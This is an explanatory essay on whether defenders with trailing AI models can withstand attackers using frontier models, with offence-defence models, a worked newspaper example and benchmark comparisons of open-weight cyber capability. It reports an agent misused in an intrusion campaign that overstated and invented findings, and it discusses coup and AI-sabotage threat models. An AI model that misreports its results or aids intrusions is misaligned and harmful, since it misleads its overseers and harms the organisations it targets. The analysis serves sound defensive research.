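# Can defenders with weaker AI hold against attackers with stronger AI?

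## The question and what a reader needs to know first

A few companies, most of them in the United States and China, build the most capable AI models. Everyone else rents those models or uses weaker ones. An attacker may therefore have the best model while the defender has one that is some months behind. The attacker may want to break into a computer network, change what many people believe, or find and follow people who are trying to stay hidden.

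A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given date, whether or not its developer has released it. A trailing model is measurably less capable than the frontier at a particular task. The definition is specific to a task because a model may be far behind at breaking into software but only slightly behind at reading records of network activity. The capability gap is the difference in skill between the attacker's model and the defender's, expressed as a difference in test scores or as months of lag.

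### Who is on each side

The side with stronger AI could be a state. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, wrote in July 2026 that the most dangerous model may be one that China trains in secret and gives only to its army and its Ministry of State Security, for drones, surveillance and repression. The stronger side could also be a company, since developers have their models before anyone else, or a few people inside a company.

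The weaker side could be a hospital that cannot send patient records to an outside firm, a newspaper protecting a source, or a country with no leading AI developer of its own. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) describe how suddenly a defender can join this group. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Mythos and Fable, its most advanced models. The company could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. Customers abroad regained access to the more widely used of the two on 1 July. Other researchers had coined the term "trailing edge" for poorly funded organisations with old systems. Woodward and Rogoyski apply it to countries whose defenders lack frontier models because of price, infrastructure or another government's export decision, while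 their adversaries attack with such models.

Even defenders with access to the best models can't always use them, because safeguards meant to stop the models from helping hackers sometimes block defenders too. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had to use Chinese open-weight models to analyse a July 2026 intrusion because of such refusals, as the cybersecurity scholar Lennart Maschmeyer recounts in the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict*.

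A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and whoever holds them can run the model. Developers of closed models keep the weights to themselves and run the models for users over the internet. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose trained weights other people can download, run and adapt. Such a model isn't necessarily open-source, since the developer may keep the training data and code. A hospital can run an open-weight model in its own building, and no developer or government can switch it off from a distance. The same is true for criminals, who can also retrain the model to drop its safeguards. The drawback is that open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones. The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, puts the gap at about six months.

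Much of the public argument about that lag concerns the opposite case, in which criminals have the open-weight model and defenders have the frontier one. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) treats the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed systems to prepare. When defenders have the weaker model, the lag gives attackers the advantage instead.

### Why people ask

People ask this question largely because they worry about concentrated power. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that a small group, or even one person, could seize a state if it alone had AI that surpassed the best human experts at cyber offence, persuasion, strategic planning and weapons design. They recommend, among other remedies, that developers share such capabilities with several independent parties. In *Concentration of power in AI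 is a risk, not a solution* (2026), Konwinski argues that an institution controlling access to frontier AI can start to see itself as the technology's governor, even if thoughtful people run it. But the parties meant to check whoever has the strongest AI will often have weaker models, so the check works only if weaker models are enough to defend against stronger ones.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that defenders with weaker AI can hold against attackers with stronger AI. He was answering a scenario in which a superhuman AI wipes out humanity, and he objected that the leader's powers soar while everyone else's stand still. He accepts that a superhuman bug finder that only the attacker has will turn up many flaws in software. But once good bug finders are openly available, developers will run them on their own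 code before releasing it, and the attacker will eventually have little left to find. Against a superhuman persuader, a person would have the help of a slightly weaker AI, running on their own device and loyal to them, that analyses what they read. Giving this help first to the politicians, civil servants and programmers who make the important decisions would already make a large difference. The defence doesn't have to be complete, because a high chance that an attack will partly fail already discourages an attacker who holds a strong position and could lose it. On this view, defence is hopeless only where one actor gets very far ahead and nobody else even roughly keeps up, so spreading the technology helps protect against attack. Companies make a similar case about today's models. In the open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), Microsoft and more than a hundred other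 companies wrote that defenders need "comparable capabilities" to those of attackers, and that relying on a handful of closed models creates single points of failure. The chip maker Nvidia, quoted in Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), says that defenders who cannot run advanced AI on their own infrastructure are held back just when speed matters most.

The main objection is that a weaker defender cannot foresee every attack a stronger AI could devise. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the AI 2027 scenario, accepts in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025) that careful preparation by a friendly rival AI could foil any particular strategy. But the attacker picks the strategy, and a stronger AI may think of one the defenders did not prepare for, or find a way to sabotage their preparations. When the weaker model finds no danger, its owner cannot tell whether there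 is none or the model has missed it. Kokotajlo thought a six-month lead was probably too much for defenders to survive during very fast AI progress, and said he would be more hopeful if several companies were within three months of the frontier. Abram Demski, replying in the same discussion, pointed out that the defensive tools would themselves come from AI systems, and that if the best of these were allied with the attacker, they could withhold the tools or build them badly. Buterin himself told 80,000 Hours that if every AI improves exponentially, the ratios of power stay the same, but that with faster-than-exponential growth a small lead widens. Broad access to AI also equips attackers. In the Anthropic statement, Amodei thinks it at least as likely that such access will help attackers more. He gives biology as his example, where a capable model might quickly turn a virus into a weapon,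 while defence against it would take years even if all went well.

The two sides also agree on some points. Kokotajlo agrees with Buterin that it is a mistake to treat a single dominant AI project as the only path forward, and that hostility to open models becomes riskier if Buterin is right. They disagree partly about timing. Davidson answered Kokotajlo that a takeover would take years, as would building physical defences, so being six months late "seems fine". That delay would matter much more against an attack that takes an afternoon, as some computer intrusions do.

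### What it means to hold

Defenders hold if they keep attackers from reaching their goal, or make it take too much time or too many resources to be worth pursuing, even if some attacks get through.

A record of no breaches is a poor test of whether a defender held. An organisation with a clean record may never have had a serious attacker, or may have failed to notice one. The test also ignores what the attacker wanted. Suppose intruders take over a receptionist's computer at a hospital, cannot reach the patient records from there, and lose access two days later. The hospital fails the test, even though the intruders leave with nothing. Suppose a second hospital loses its systems to ransomware, malicious software that locks up data until the victim pays, and rebuilds them from offline copies without paying. This hospital held if the attackers wanted money, but not if they wanted to disrupt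 its operations.

The wider notion of resilience fits these cases. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the ability to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks. Multi-factor login helps a network resist an intrusion, splitting the network into sealed segments helps it absorb one, and offline backups let it recover.

The definition also applies to the other two kinds of attack. A propaganda campaign may change some readers' opinions but not the outcome of the vote it targeted. An observer may unmask one anonymous writer after weeks of work but be unable to unmask ten thousand.

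Cost matters because it affects whether an attacker tries again. The offence-defence balance compares what an attacker must spend to succeed with what a defender must spend to stop the attack. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a March 2026 report by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in which the best public model got more than halfway through a simulated attack on a company network, for about £65 an attempt. At that price, one failure would not deter an attacker, so a defender who hopes to hold out by making attacks expensive has to make a great many of them fail.

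### How an intrusion works

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone do what the software should forbid, such as reading another user's files. An exploit is a working method of using a vulnerability. People often know about a flaw before anyone can exploit it, and building the exploit may be harder than finding the flaw. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers know about but the software's maker does not. A patch is a correction to the software, and it protects only the machines on which it is installed. The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming visible to outsiders and the fix reaching users. During that time, outsiders can study the fix to work out what was wrong.

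Most intrusions go through several stages:

1. Reconnaissance: the attacker learns which machines, programs and people the target has.
2. Entry: an exploit, a stolen password or a deceptive email gets the attacker onto one machine.
3. Lateral movement: the attacker collects more passwords and moves from that machine to others.
4. Persistence: the attacker arranges a way back in, in case the defender closes the first one.
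5. The aim itself: copying data, locking it up for ransom, or destroying it.

An agent is an AI model that uses tools, such as a computer's command line, to take many steps towards a goal with little supervision. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, directs its search and checks its results. Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 that a state-sponsored group had built a harness around the company's coding agent and used it to target roughly thirty organisations. The agent did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, from reconnaissance to sorting the stolen data, and got into a few of its targets. Woodward and Rogoyski note that it also overstated and invented findings, so the human operators had to check its results.

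Defenders are familiar with false positives, which are alarms or matches that turn out to be wrong. Even a low error rate can produce enough of them to swamp a defence. Suppose a monitoring model examines a million events a day, ten of them hostile. It catches all ten and wrongly flags one harmless event in a thousand. That makes about 1,000 false alarms and ten true ones, so only about one alarm in a hundred is real, and somebody has to check them all. If the error rate were ten times lower, about one alarm in eleven would be real. An observer searching a million people for one anonymous writer has the same problem.

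### Whether AI favours attack or defence

Bengio and colleagues judge it uncertain whether attackers or defenders will gain more from AI. A model that can find a flaw for an attacker can also find it for a defender, who can then patch it. In one US government competition, an AI system found 77 per cent of the flaws that the organisers had planted in real software. They think much depends on who gets access to models, which research is funded, and what standards exist for AI tools. Defenders of critical services, unlike attackers, need to know that a tool is reliable before they adopt it. Their evidence predates December 2025. No one had reported a fully autonomous attack in the real world by then, and models have improved a great deal since. Maschmeyer, writing for the Irregular Warfare Initiative in 2026, expects defenders to gain in the long run, because he thinks attack depends on creativity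 and deception, which AI does poorly, and defence on fast detection, which it does well. He expects attackers to benefit first, while defenders are slow to adopt AI.

These assessments mostly cover what happens as both sides' models improve, when the two sides have similar tools. How much it hurts a defender to have a weaker model than the attacker is a separate question, and its answer could differ. Even if AI favours defence in general, a hospital whose model is six months behind the attacker's could lose to flaws that only the attacker's model can find. The hospital could also hold in a world where AI favours attack, because its backups are offline. Woodward and Rogoyski come closer to the unequal case when they conclude that the balance differs by actor, with well-resourced defenders perhaps gaining while trailing ones fall further behind.

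Anyone judging a particular defence should therefore start with what the attacker wants and what each side must do to win. They should then ask how large the gap is between the two models at the tasks involved, and where that gap makes a difference. In computer security, that depends on whether the stronger model finds flaws that the weaker one misses, whether fixes arrive before the attacker uses those flaws, whether the defender can detect and remove an intruder, and which protections work regardless of the defender's model. The same questions apply to persuasion and surveillance, but the answers need more caution because much of the evidence there comes from tests of one side alone. The resulting verdict applies only to that defender facing that kind of attacker.

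## Describing the contest: what each side must do to win

A defender whose AI is six months behind may lose outright or be barely affected, depending on what each side must do to win.

An intruder needs one usable route to its goal, while the defender has to close every route or catch the intruder on the way. The flaws that matter are those the attacker's model finds and the defender's model misses, even if there are only a few. A hospital that has fixed 99 of its 100 flaws can still lose its patient records through the last one.

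In persuasion, each side's messages partly cancel the effect of the other's. Suppose the attacker's messages alone would move support for a proposal by six points, and the defender's replies alone would move it five points the other way. If the effects simply add, the attacker gains one point, which could decide a referendum split 50–50 but not one split 60–40. The defender's losses grow gradually as its model gets weaker. But the effects cancel only among people who see both sides' messages, so even a defender with an equally persuasive model loses ground among people its replies don't reach.

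In surveillance, people who want to stay anonymous must publish or hide first, and an observer can store what they leave behind and analyse it years later. Unlike a software maker, who can still fix an old flaw, a whistleblower can't recall an article that others have copied. The capability gap therefore includes all the progress AI makes in the meantime. If a writer disguises their style with a model six months behind the frontier, and an observer analyses the text five years later with the best model then available, the gap is five and a half years. Using the best model on the day of publication would have removed only six months of it. The writer wins if their identity stops being valuable before anyone can uncover it, or if the text never contained enough information to identify them.

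### Why more effort can favour attack first and defence later

As AI makes searching for flaws easier, both sides will do more of it. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) ask which side benefits from such growth. They compare defence to a wall along a border. A wall along half the border achieves little because attackers can walk round it, so doubling its length to cover the whole border makes it far more than twice as effective.

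In their model of software, a program contains N flaws. The attacker puts in enough effort to find A of them and the defender enough to find D. Each side's finds are a random draw, unrelated to the other's. The defender fixes what it finds, so the attacker keeps only the flaws that the defender missed. As long as neither A nor D exceeds N, the expected number is:

zero-days the attacker holds = A × (N − D) / N

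In a system with 100 flaws, where the attacker and defender put equal effort into finding them, the attacker is left with 9 flaws that still work if each side finds 10, 25 if each finds 50, 9 again if each finds 90, and none if each finds all 100. At low effort, the two sides mostly find different flaws, so most of the defender's fixes are for flaws the attacker would never have used. At high effort, the defender has found nearly all the flaws, so few are left for the attacker to find alone.

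The model allows the two sides to spend different amounts. If the attacker always puts in twice the defender's effort, its stock peaks at 50 flaws instead of 25, but still falls to zero once the defender has found all 100. The model does assume that the two sides have similar skill, meaning that either can find every flaw with enough effort. Weaker AI then has the same effect as a smaller budget, and the defender can make up for it by searching longer. If the defender's AI can't find five of the 100 flaws at any budget, an attacker who finds all 100 always keeps those five, and more spending helps the defender only until it has found the other 95.

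Garfinkel and Dafoe also assume that nobody adds new flaws during the contest and that it lasts a single round. They set aside any advantage from moving first, so their result has little bearing on surveillance. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) replaces the single round with a continuous process in which flaws arrive and leave. When AI speeds up both sides fourfold, the number of open flaws keeps the same distribution, though successful attacks come more often. When AI speeds up only the attackers, the number of open flaws grows substantially.

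Another assumption, that the two sides find flaws independently, is already failing. Willy Tarreau, a longtime Linux developer quoted by Willison (2026), reported daily cases of different people sending in the same bug, which had never happened before. According to new Linux documentation quoted in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*, several researchers using AI find the same bugs at about the same time, often on the same day. Garfinkel and Dafoe found that such overlap helps the defender, because its fixes then remove flaws that the attacker has also found. The overlap helps less when the attacker's model is stronger, because the attacker can still use flaws that the defender's model cannot find.

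### How fast each side finds and fixes flaws

Searchers for software flaws differ in how fast they start finding them and how long they continue. Lohn and Jackson (2022), in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, modelled the rate of discovery as a power law, a starting rate multiplied by time to the power of minus b. The larger b is, the faster the rate falls. They used a b of 3 for fuzzing, in which a program feeds software many varied inputs until something crashes, and 0.4 for a group of people who search separately and pool their finds.

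If b is above 1, a searcher can find only a finite number of flaws, however long the search lasts. If b is 3, for example, 99 per cent of the flaws found after the first hour are found by the tenth. If b is below 1, the total grows without limit. At 0.4, ten times as much searching yields about four times as many flaws. Lohn and Jackson concluded that tools which merely search faster help defenders, who can exhaust the findable flaws before releasing the software. Tools that keep finding new flaws for longer may do more harm than good.

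They did not model the two kinds of searcher as opponents, but their model shows what would happen if they were. If the defender's model stops finding new flaws and the attacker's doesn't, doubling the defender's running time gains almost nothing, while the attacker keeps finding more. To judge a weaker model, we therefore need to know whether it finds the same flaws more slowly or stops finding new ones earlier.

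Finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until the fix is installed. In the data that Lohn and Jackson used, about 80 per cent of flaws had a patch by the day they became public, and about half had a working exploit within 50 days. But after 100 days, about half of all machines had patches against half of all flaws. In their model, installing patches five times faster lowers peak exposure by about 25 per cent, while writing patches instantly lowers it by about 13 per cent. If AI wrote both exploits and patches instantly, 30 per cent more systems would be exposed on day 100 than without it, because installation would still be slow. The data on these delays predate 2022, but administrators still hesitate for the same reason, which is that a patch might break their systems. A hospital can shorten the wait with better testing and automatic updates, even if its AI model is weak.

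### What attack and defence cost

*Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), warns that the cost of running AI could favour attackers in the future. Traditional security software costs almost nothing to run on one more machine, but the strongest AI models cost money every time they run, and they perform better the longer they run. A defender may be unable to afford a long AI search of everything it owns, while an attacker can pick one part and search that thoroughly. *Tipping the Scales* holds that AI at present tends to favour defenders at the margin, because it lets them watch large networks at machine speed.

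The argument is weaker for shared software, because a flaw needs to be found only once, however many organisations run the program, and the program's maker or a group of users can pay for the search. *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (Breunig, 2026) favours widely used open-source code for the same reason, though attackers will also spend more on a program that gives them access to many organisations. The argument remains strong for code that only one organisation uses, such as a newspaper's own system for receiving tips.

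A defender with a weaker model may also be limited by the model's ability rather than its price. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026) found that an open-weight model had the lowest cost per bug, at $11, but on equal budgets the open-weight models found 13 to 19 bugs each and the best model found 116. Breunig compares security to a lottery in which the side that buys more tokens (the units of text for which AI companies charge) wins. Salvatore Sanfilippo, a programmer who writes as antirez, rejects the comparison. He points to a bug in the operating system OpenBSD that arises only from the combination of a missing check, a number that overflows and a branch of code that should never run. In his trials, weaker models sometimes guessed at one of these pieces but never worked out how they fit together, and he argues that no number of runs would change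 that. If his experience with this one bug is typical, the defender needs a better model more than a bigger budget.

The other cost argument is that cheaper attacks would put more organisations at risk. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, argue that skilled labour used to be so scarce that attackers saved tailored attacks for valuable victims. AI agents can try thousands of targets at almost no extra cost, so an attacker can fail nearly every time and still profit. It would then become worthwhile to attack even small organisations with obscure software.

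An attack pays if the chance of success times the value of a success exceeds the price of an attempt. If an attempt costs $100 and a success is worth $50,000, the attacker breaks even with one success in 500 attempts. Frontier attempts cost far more. Breunig put AISI's trials of Mythos on a simulated company network at $12,500 each. Three of the ten succeeded, so each success cost about $42,000, more than most criminals could hope to get from a small newspaper.

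That protection does not last, because the price of a given level of skill keeps falling. *Tipping the Scales* estimates that it falls at least tenfold a year, which would bring the same success down to about $4,200 after a year. Crosley, in *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work*, reports that by July 2026, three months after the Mythos trials, four publicly released closed models had completed the same attack, and an open-weight model had done so once in ten attempts. Attackers are therefore likely to run mass attacks with cheaper models first and reserve the frontier model for targets they especially want. Zhuo and colleagues argue this from economics, and no field data yet show attackers working this way. They acknowledge the objection that criminals may avoid unreliable tools, but reply that early phishing kits were unreliable too and still made money.

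Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, work out when an attacker gives up. Their model is a race to find a single weakness, in which the attacker sees the defender's preparations before deciding how hard to search. It doesn't search at all if

m × μ ≥ v × r / c

Here m is the rate at which the defender finds the weakness, and μ is the rate at which it repairs a break-in. On the attacker's side, v is the value of each day inside, r is the rate of discovery per unit of effort, and c is the cost of that effort. A stronger attacking model raises r. If r doubles against a defender who was just at the deterrence threshold, the chance of a break-in rises from zero to 29 per cent. The defender can restore deterrence by doubling either m or μ. A newspaper with a weaker model may be unable to raise m, but it can still raise μ by practising how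 to remove intruders and rebuild its systems.

### An invented newspaper

This example uses invented numbers to show how these factors combine. An independent newspaper runs software with 100 flaws, of which 70 are easy to find, 25 medium and 5 hard. The attacker has a frontier model, and the newspaper has a trailing one. In one pass, the newspaper's model searches all the software, and the staff fix whatever it finds.

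For each class of flaw, let n be the number of flaws, a the share that the attacker finds, d the share that one defensive pass finds, and k the number of passes. A flaw survives one pass with probability 1 − d, and k independent passes with probability (1 − d)^k. The expected number of flaws that the attacker knows and the newspaper hasn't found is the sum over the classes of

n × a × (1 − d)^k

| Flaws | Number | Attacker finds | One pass finds | Left after 1 pass | Left after 10 passes |
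|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 70 | 99% | 95% | 3.5 | 0.0 |
| Medium | 25 | 80% | 40% | 12.0 | 0.1 |
| Hard | 5 | 40% | 2% | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| All (rounded) | 100 | | | 17.4 | 1.8 |

Before any pass, the attacker knows roughly 91 of the 100 flaws. Ten passes by the newspaper remove about 98 per cent of those, and nearly all the rest are hard to find. The chance that the attacker still has at least one flaw is 88 per cent, which is one minus the product of 1 − a × (1 − d)^k over all 100 flaws. If the newspaper found flaws at the attacker's rates, the expected number left after ten passes would be about 0.01.

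More passes would help, but slowly. Majumdar and Chavan prove that the chance of any flaw remaining after t rounds is at most N × (1 − ε)^t, where N is the number of flaws at the start and ε is the smallest chance of finding a given remaining flaw in one round. Their formula gives 196 rounds to be 90 per cent sure of having found all five hard flaws if ε is 2 per cent, and ten rounds if ε is 40 per cent. The guarantee holds only if every fix works and stays in place, and every missed flaw still has a nonzero chance of being found.

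### Why ten runs are not ten independent searches

Repeated runs of one model tend to miss the same flaws, so the figure of 1.8 is probably too low. Suppose the newspaper's model finds half of the medium flaws 80 per cent of the time and can never find the other half. Its average is still 40 per cent, so the first pass gives the same result as before. But after ten passes the attacker still has about ten medium flaws, and 11.6 flaws in all.

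The same thing happens in milder form whenever some flaws in a class are harder than others. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) gives the general formula for the share of problems still unsolved after k tries, which is the average of (1 − p)^k, where p is the chance of solving a given problem on one try. This share is always at least as large as it would be if every problem had the average p, because the hard problems make up more of what remains unsolved after each try. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025), the failure rate on each problem falls exponentially with more attempts, but overall performance improves much more slowly when enough problems have a tiny chance of success.

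Tests on software show that repeated attempts are not independent. *HoF-Bench* (2026) tested models on 95 real flaws that AI systems had previously discovered. The best model found 65 in four passes. Its first pass must have found at least about 45, since the extra passes added at most about 20 for any model. If the first pass found 45, four independent passes with equal chances on every flaw would have found about 88. In *Discovery or Memorization?* (2026), researchers reran ten failures and ten successes under the same conditions. All ten failures failed again, and five of the successes became failures, so one success can be luck, but a failure tends to persist. In *MobileCybench* (2026), both attempts produced a working attack in 47 cases, and in 42 of those they used exactly the same vulnerabilities.

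Adding a different model helps more than running the same one again, but the gain is limited because different models tend to miss the same bugs. In *HoF-Bench*, twelve passes split among three cheap models found 70 flaws for $66, while four passes of the best single model found 65 for $128. In *PROBE* (2026), a second model found 87 per cent of the bugs that all nine runs of a first model had caught, but only 5 per cent of those that all nine had missed. The newspaper should spend its later passes on other models, but shouldn't expect their results to be independent of the first model's.

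### Layers and detection

A flaw in the public website doesn't by itself expose the newspaper's confidential files. Suppose the attacker must also break into the staff network and then the server that holds the files. Suppose too that each layer runs different software with the same mix of flaws. The chance that all three have an opening is 0.88 × 0.88 × 0.88, or about 68 per cent. Three layers help less than one might expect because the weak model is likely to have left an opening in each. If all three run the same software, one flaw may open them all, which raises the chance back to 88 per cent.

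Detection changes the result much more. Suppose the attack takes ten steps, and at each one the newspaper has a 15 per cent chance of noticing the intruder and throwing it out in time. The attacker gets through all ten with probability 0.85^10, or about 20 per cent. Multiplying this by 68 per cent gives the attacker an overall chance of about 13 per cent. If the chance of detection at each step is only 5 per cent, the attacker's overall chance is about 41 per cent.

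Lohn and Jackson found the same effect in a model of phishing, where the attacker gets in by deceiving someone rather than by exploiting a software flaw. The attacker's chance of getting in without raising an alarm was 28 per cent with ordinary emails and 84 per cent with messages as convincing as carefully tailored human ones. A filter that caught a quarter of the messages brought the chance back down to 28 per cent, and the attacker's best strategy was then to send only two.

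Some evidence from live contests also suggests that long attacks are fragile. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) analyses competitions in which AI agents attacked and defended under the same constraints. When a defence counted only if the service stayed running, defenders did about as well as attackers did at getting in. Attacks with several stages often failed to finish within the 15 minutes allowed. A real intruder may have months, so this is better evidence that the number of steps matters than of how much it matters.

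The table shows how the attacker's chance in the invented example changes when one input changes and the others stay the same.

| Case | Attacker's chance |
|---|---|
| Ten passes, three separate layers, ten steps, 15% detection per step | 13% |
| The newspaper makes one pass | 20% |
| One flaw opens all three layers | 17% |
| The attacker finds 80% of hard flaws, up from 40% | 19% |
| Each pass finds 10% of hard flaws, up from 2% | 4% |
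| The attack needs only five steps | 30% |
| Detection is 5% per step | 41% |
| The newspaper detects nothing | 68% |

The chance of detecting the attacker at each step and the number of steps make the largest differences, because their effects multiply over the whole attack. Among the inputs that depend on the search for flaws, the most important is how often the newspaper's model finds the hard ones. Raising that rate from 2 to 10 per cent helps far more than going from one pass to ten. The attacker's skill matters less than one might expect, because even the weaker attacker usually has a way in and the defence depends mostly on catching the attacker.

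These figures are for a single attempt. If the attacker can try again and the newspaper learns nothing from catching it, its chance of success rises from 13 per cent to about 45 per cent after five attempts and 60 per cent after ten. It can't exceed 68 per cent, because in the remaining cases at least one layer has no opening. So the defence also depends on whether staff use each alarm to find and close the route the intruder took.

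The newspaper can estimate some of these inputs by counting the steps an attacker must take to reach its files and by hiring testers to see how often its staff notice the testers. It can't count the flaws that only a stronger model would find, so unless someone with such a model checks the software, the newspaper has to plan as if a few remain.

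## Measuring how far the defender's model is behind

The newspaper can, however, find out roughly how far its own model is behind the frontier, because government institutes, research groups and AI companies all publish estimates. Most give the gap in months, which is a poor measure of the difference in skill unless one also knows how fast the frontier was moving.

### How testers work out a lag in months

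Testers give a trailing model a set of tasks and look for an earlier frontier model that did about as well. The lag is the time between the two release dates. For example, the Chinese company Z.ai released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 in June 2026. On one set of security tasks, it did about as well as Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, so its lag on those tasks was four months.

That figure is right only on the day of release, and the lag grows afterwards. If a hospital was still running GLM-5.2, its model was six months behind by August and ten months behind by December. The method is also coarse, because leading models come out only every month or two. When a trailing model's score falls between two of them, testers have to pick one.

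### What a month is worth

AISI tracks the length of the tasks a model can complete with 80 per cent reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, according to the news site The Decoder. A model with a six-month lead can complete tasks about 1.7 times as long as its opponent can at the slower rate, and about 2.4 times as long at the faster rate. Two models from April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, went well beyond even the faster trend. AISI could not tell whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

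The change can be far larger on particular tasks. Anthropic had Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, released two months apart, write exploits for the Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 produced 2 working exploits in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview produced 181, according to the forum post *Claude Mythos Preview*. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find flaws in code and confirm they are real, the two models scored 66.6 and 83.1 per cent. A defender two months behind would therefore have been somewhat worse at finding flaws, but almost unable to build the exploits its opponent could.

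Exploit scores can fall this steeply because an exploit often has several steps, all of which must work. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that what concerned Anthropic most about Mythos Preview was its ability both to turn flaws into the building blocks of an attack and to combine these into a complete one. If an exploit needs five steps, a model that manages each step 90 per cent of the time completes the exploit 59 per cent of the time, while one that manages each step half the time completes it only 3 per cent of the time.

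The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, also reports the gap as a difference in scores. On its scale, a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten (NIST, 2026). If the frontier model solves a task 99 per cent of the time, a model 400 points behind solves it about 91 per cent of the time, but if the frontier model solves it half the time, the weaker model solves it only about 9 per cent of the time. The same gap therefore makes little difference on routine tasks but a large one on tasks that the best models can only just do.

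### AISI's comparison of July 2026

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, with earlier closed models.

The first part used 70 narrow tasks, each testing one skill, such as finding and exploiting flaws, working out what a compiled program does, attacking websites or breaking cryptography. Eighteen tasks required only a general technical background, 25 were at the level of someone with one to three years in security, 19 at three to ten years, and 8 at more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. At all four levels, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months earlier. V4-Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, released five months before it. The same models performed about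 equally when AISI allowed 50 million tokens per task on its full set of 96 tasks, so the 2.5 million token limit does not explain the lag.

The second part used cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for testing attack or defence skill. One range, "The Last Ones", is a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. The attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. The model starts with a foothold inside the network, which no one is defending. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled, getting about as far as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and was not at the frontier in security.

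AISI concluded from these results that the open-weight models trailed by 4 to 7 months. It had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The new range fits GLM-5.2 well but understates V4-Pro's lag on the long attack, which must be more than seven months.

AISI regards the range results as weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than narrow tasks. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks a particular security skill or because it can't keep a long plan going. The security company Irregular leans towards the second explanation. Its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* attributes the remaining gap on another set of long attacks more to reliability and efficiency over a long operation than to basic knowledge. If Irregular is right, a weaker model may serve a defender better on short jobs,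 such as checking one file or one alarm, than on a long investigation.

The open-weight models were much cheaper to run. A full run on the range cost about $85 with either version of Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On narrow tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 compared with $0.28 for V4-Pro. These are list prices, and real costs may differ. A defender could buy about 70 runs of V4-Pro for the price of one Opus run, but repeated runs of one model tend to miss the same things.

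AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it did not adjust its setup to get the best out of them. It also warns that the study can't be used to predict whether later open-weight models will match the jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. GLM-5.2 had caught up with the frontier as it stood in February, before the large jump in April.

### Newer open-weight models

The next leading open-weight model, Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did not match that jump. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, against step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable US models. UK AISI and CAISI also ran ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, and scores how far it gets towards a full exploit. Kimi K3 never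 reached the last stage, which is making V8 run any code the attacker chooses, while the most capable models reached it on 20 of the 41 on average.

Z.ai then released GLM-5.3 in August 2026. It has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and in the model card, *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai credits all of its gains to further training of that base. Z.ai reports that GLM-5.3's scores for building exploits more than doubled. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that CAISI assessed the model in September and found it the most capable open-weight model in security.

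Fasano and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, ran their own comparison. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts to build an exploit, and Mythos Preview in 56. The difference could easily be due to chance, so on this test an open-weight model had caught up with the frontier of about four months earlier. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and had restricted access to Mythos Preview because the model was skilled at attack, so it has an interest in showing that a rival released a similarly skilled model without proper safeguards. But a company gains little commercially by reporting that a rival's cheaper model nearly equals its own, and CAISI also gave GLM-5.3 a high score for building exploits.

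Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports a longer lag in *Open-weight models*, a collection of its findings. In October 2026, Epoch ranked GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models on its index of security skill, level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier.

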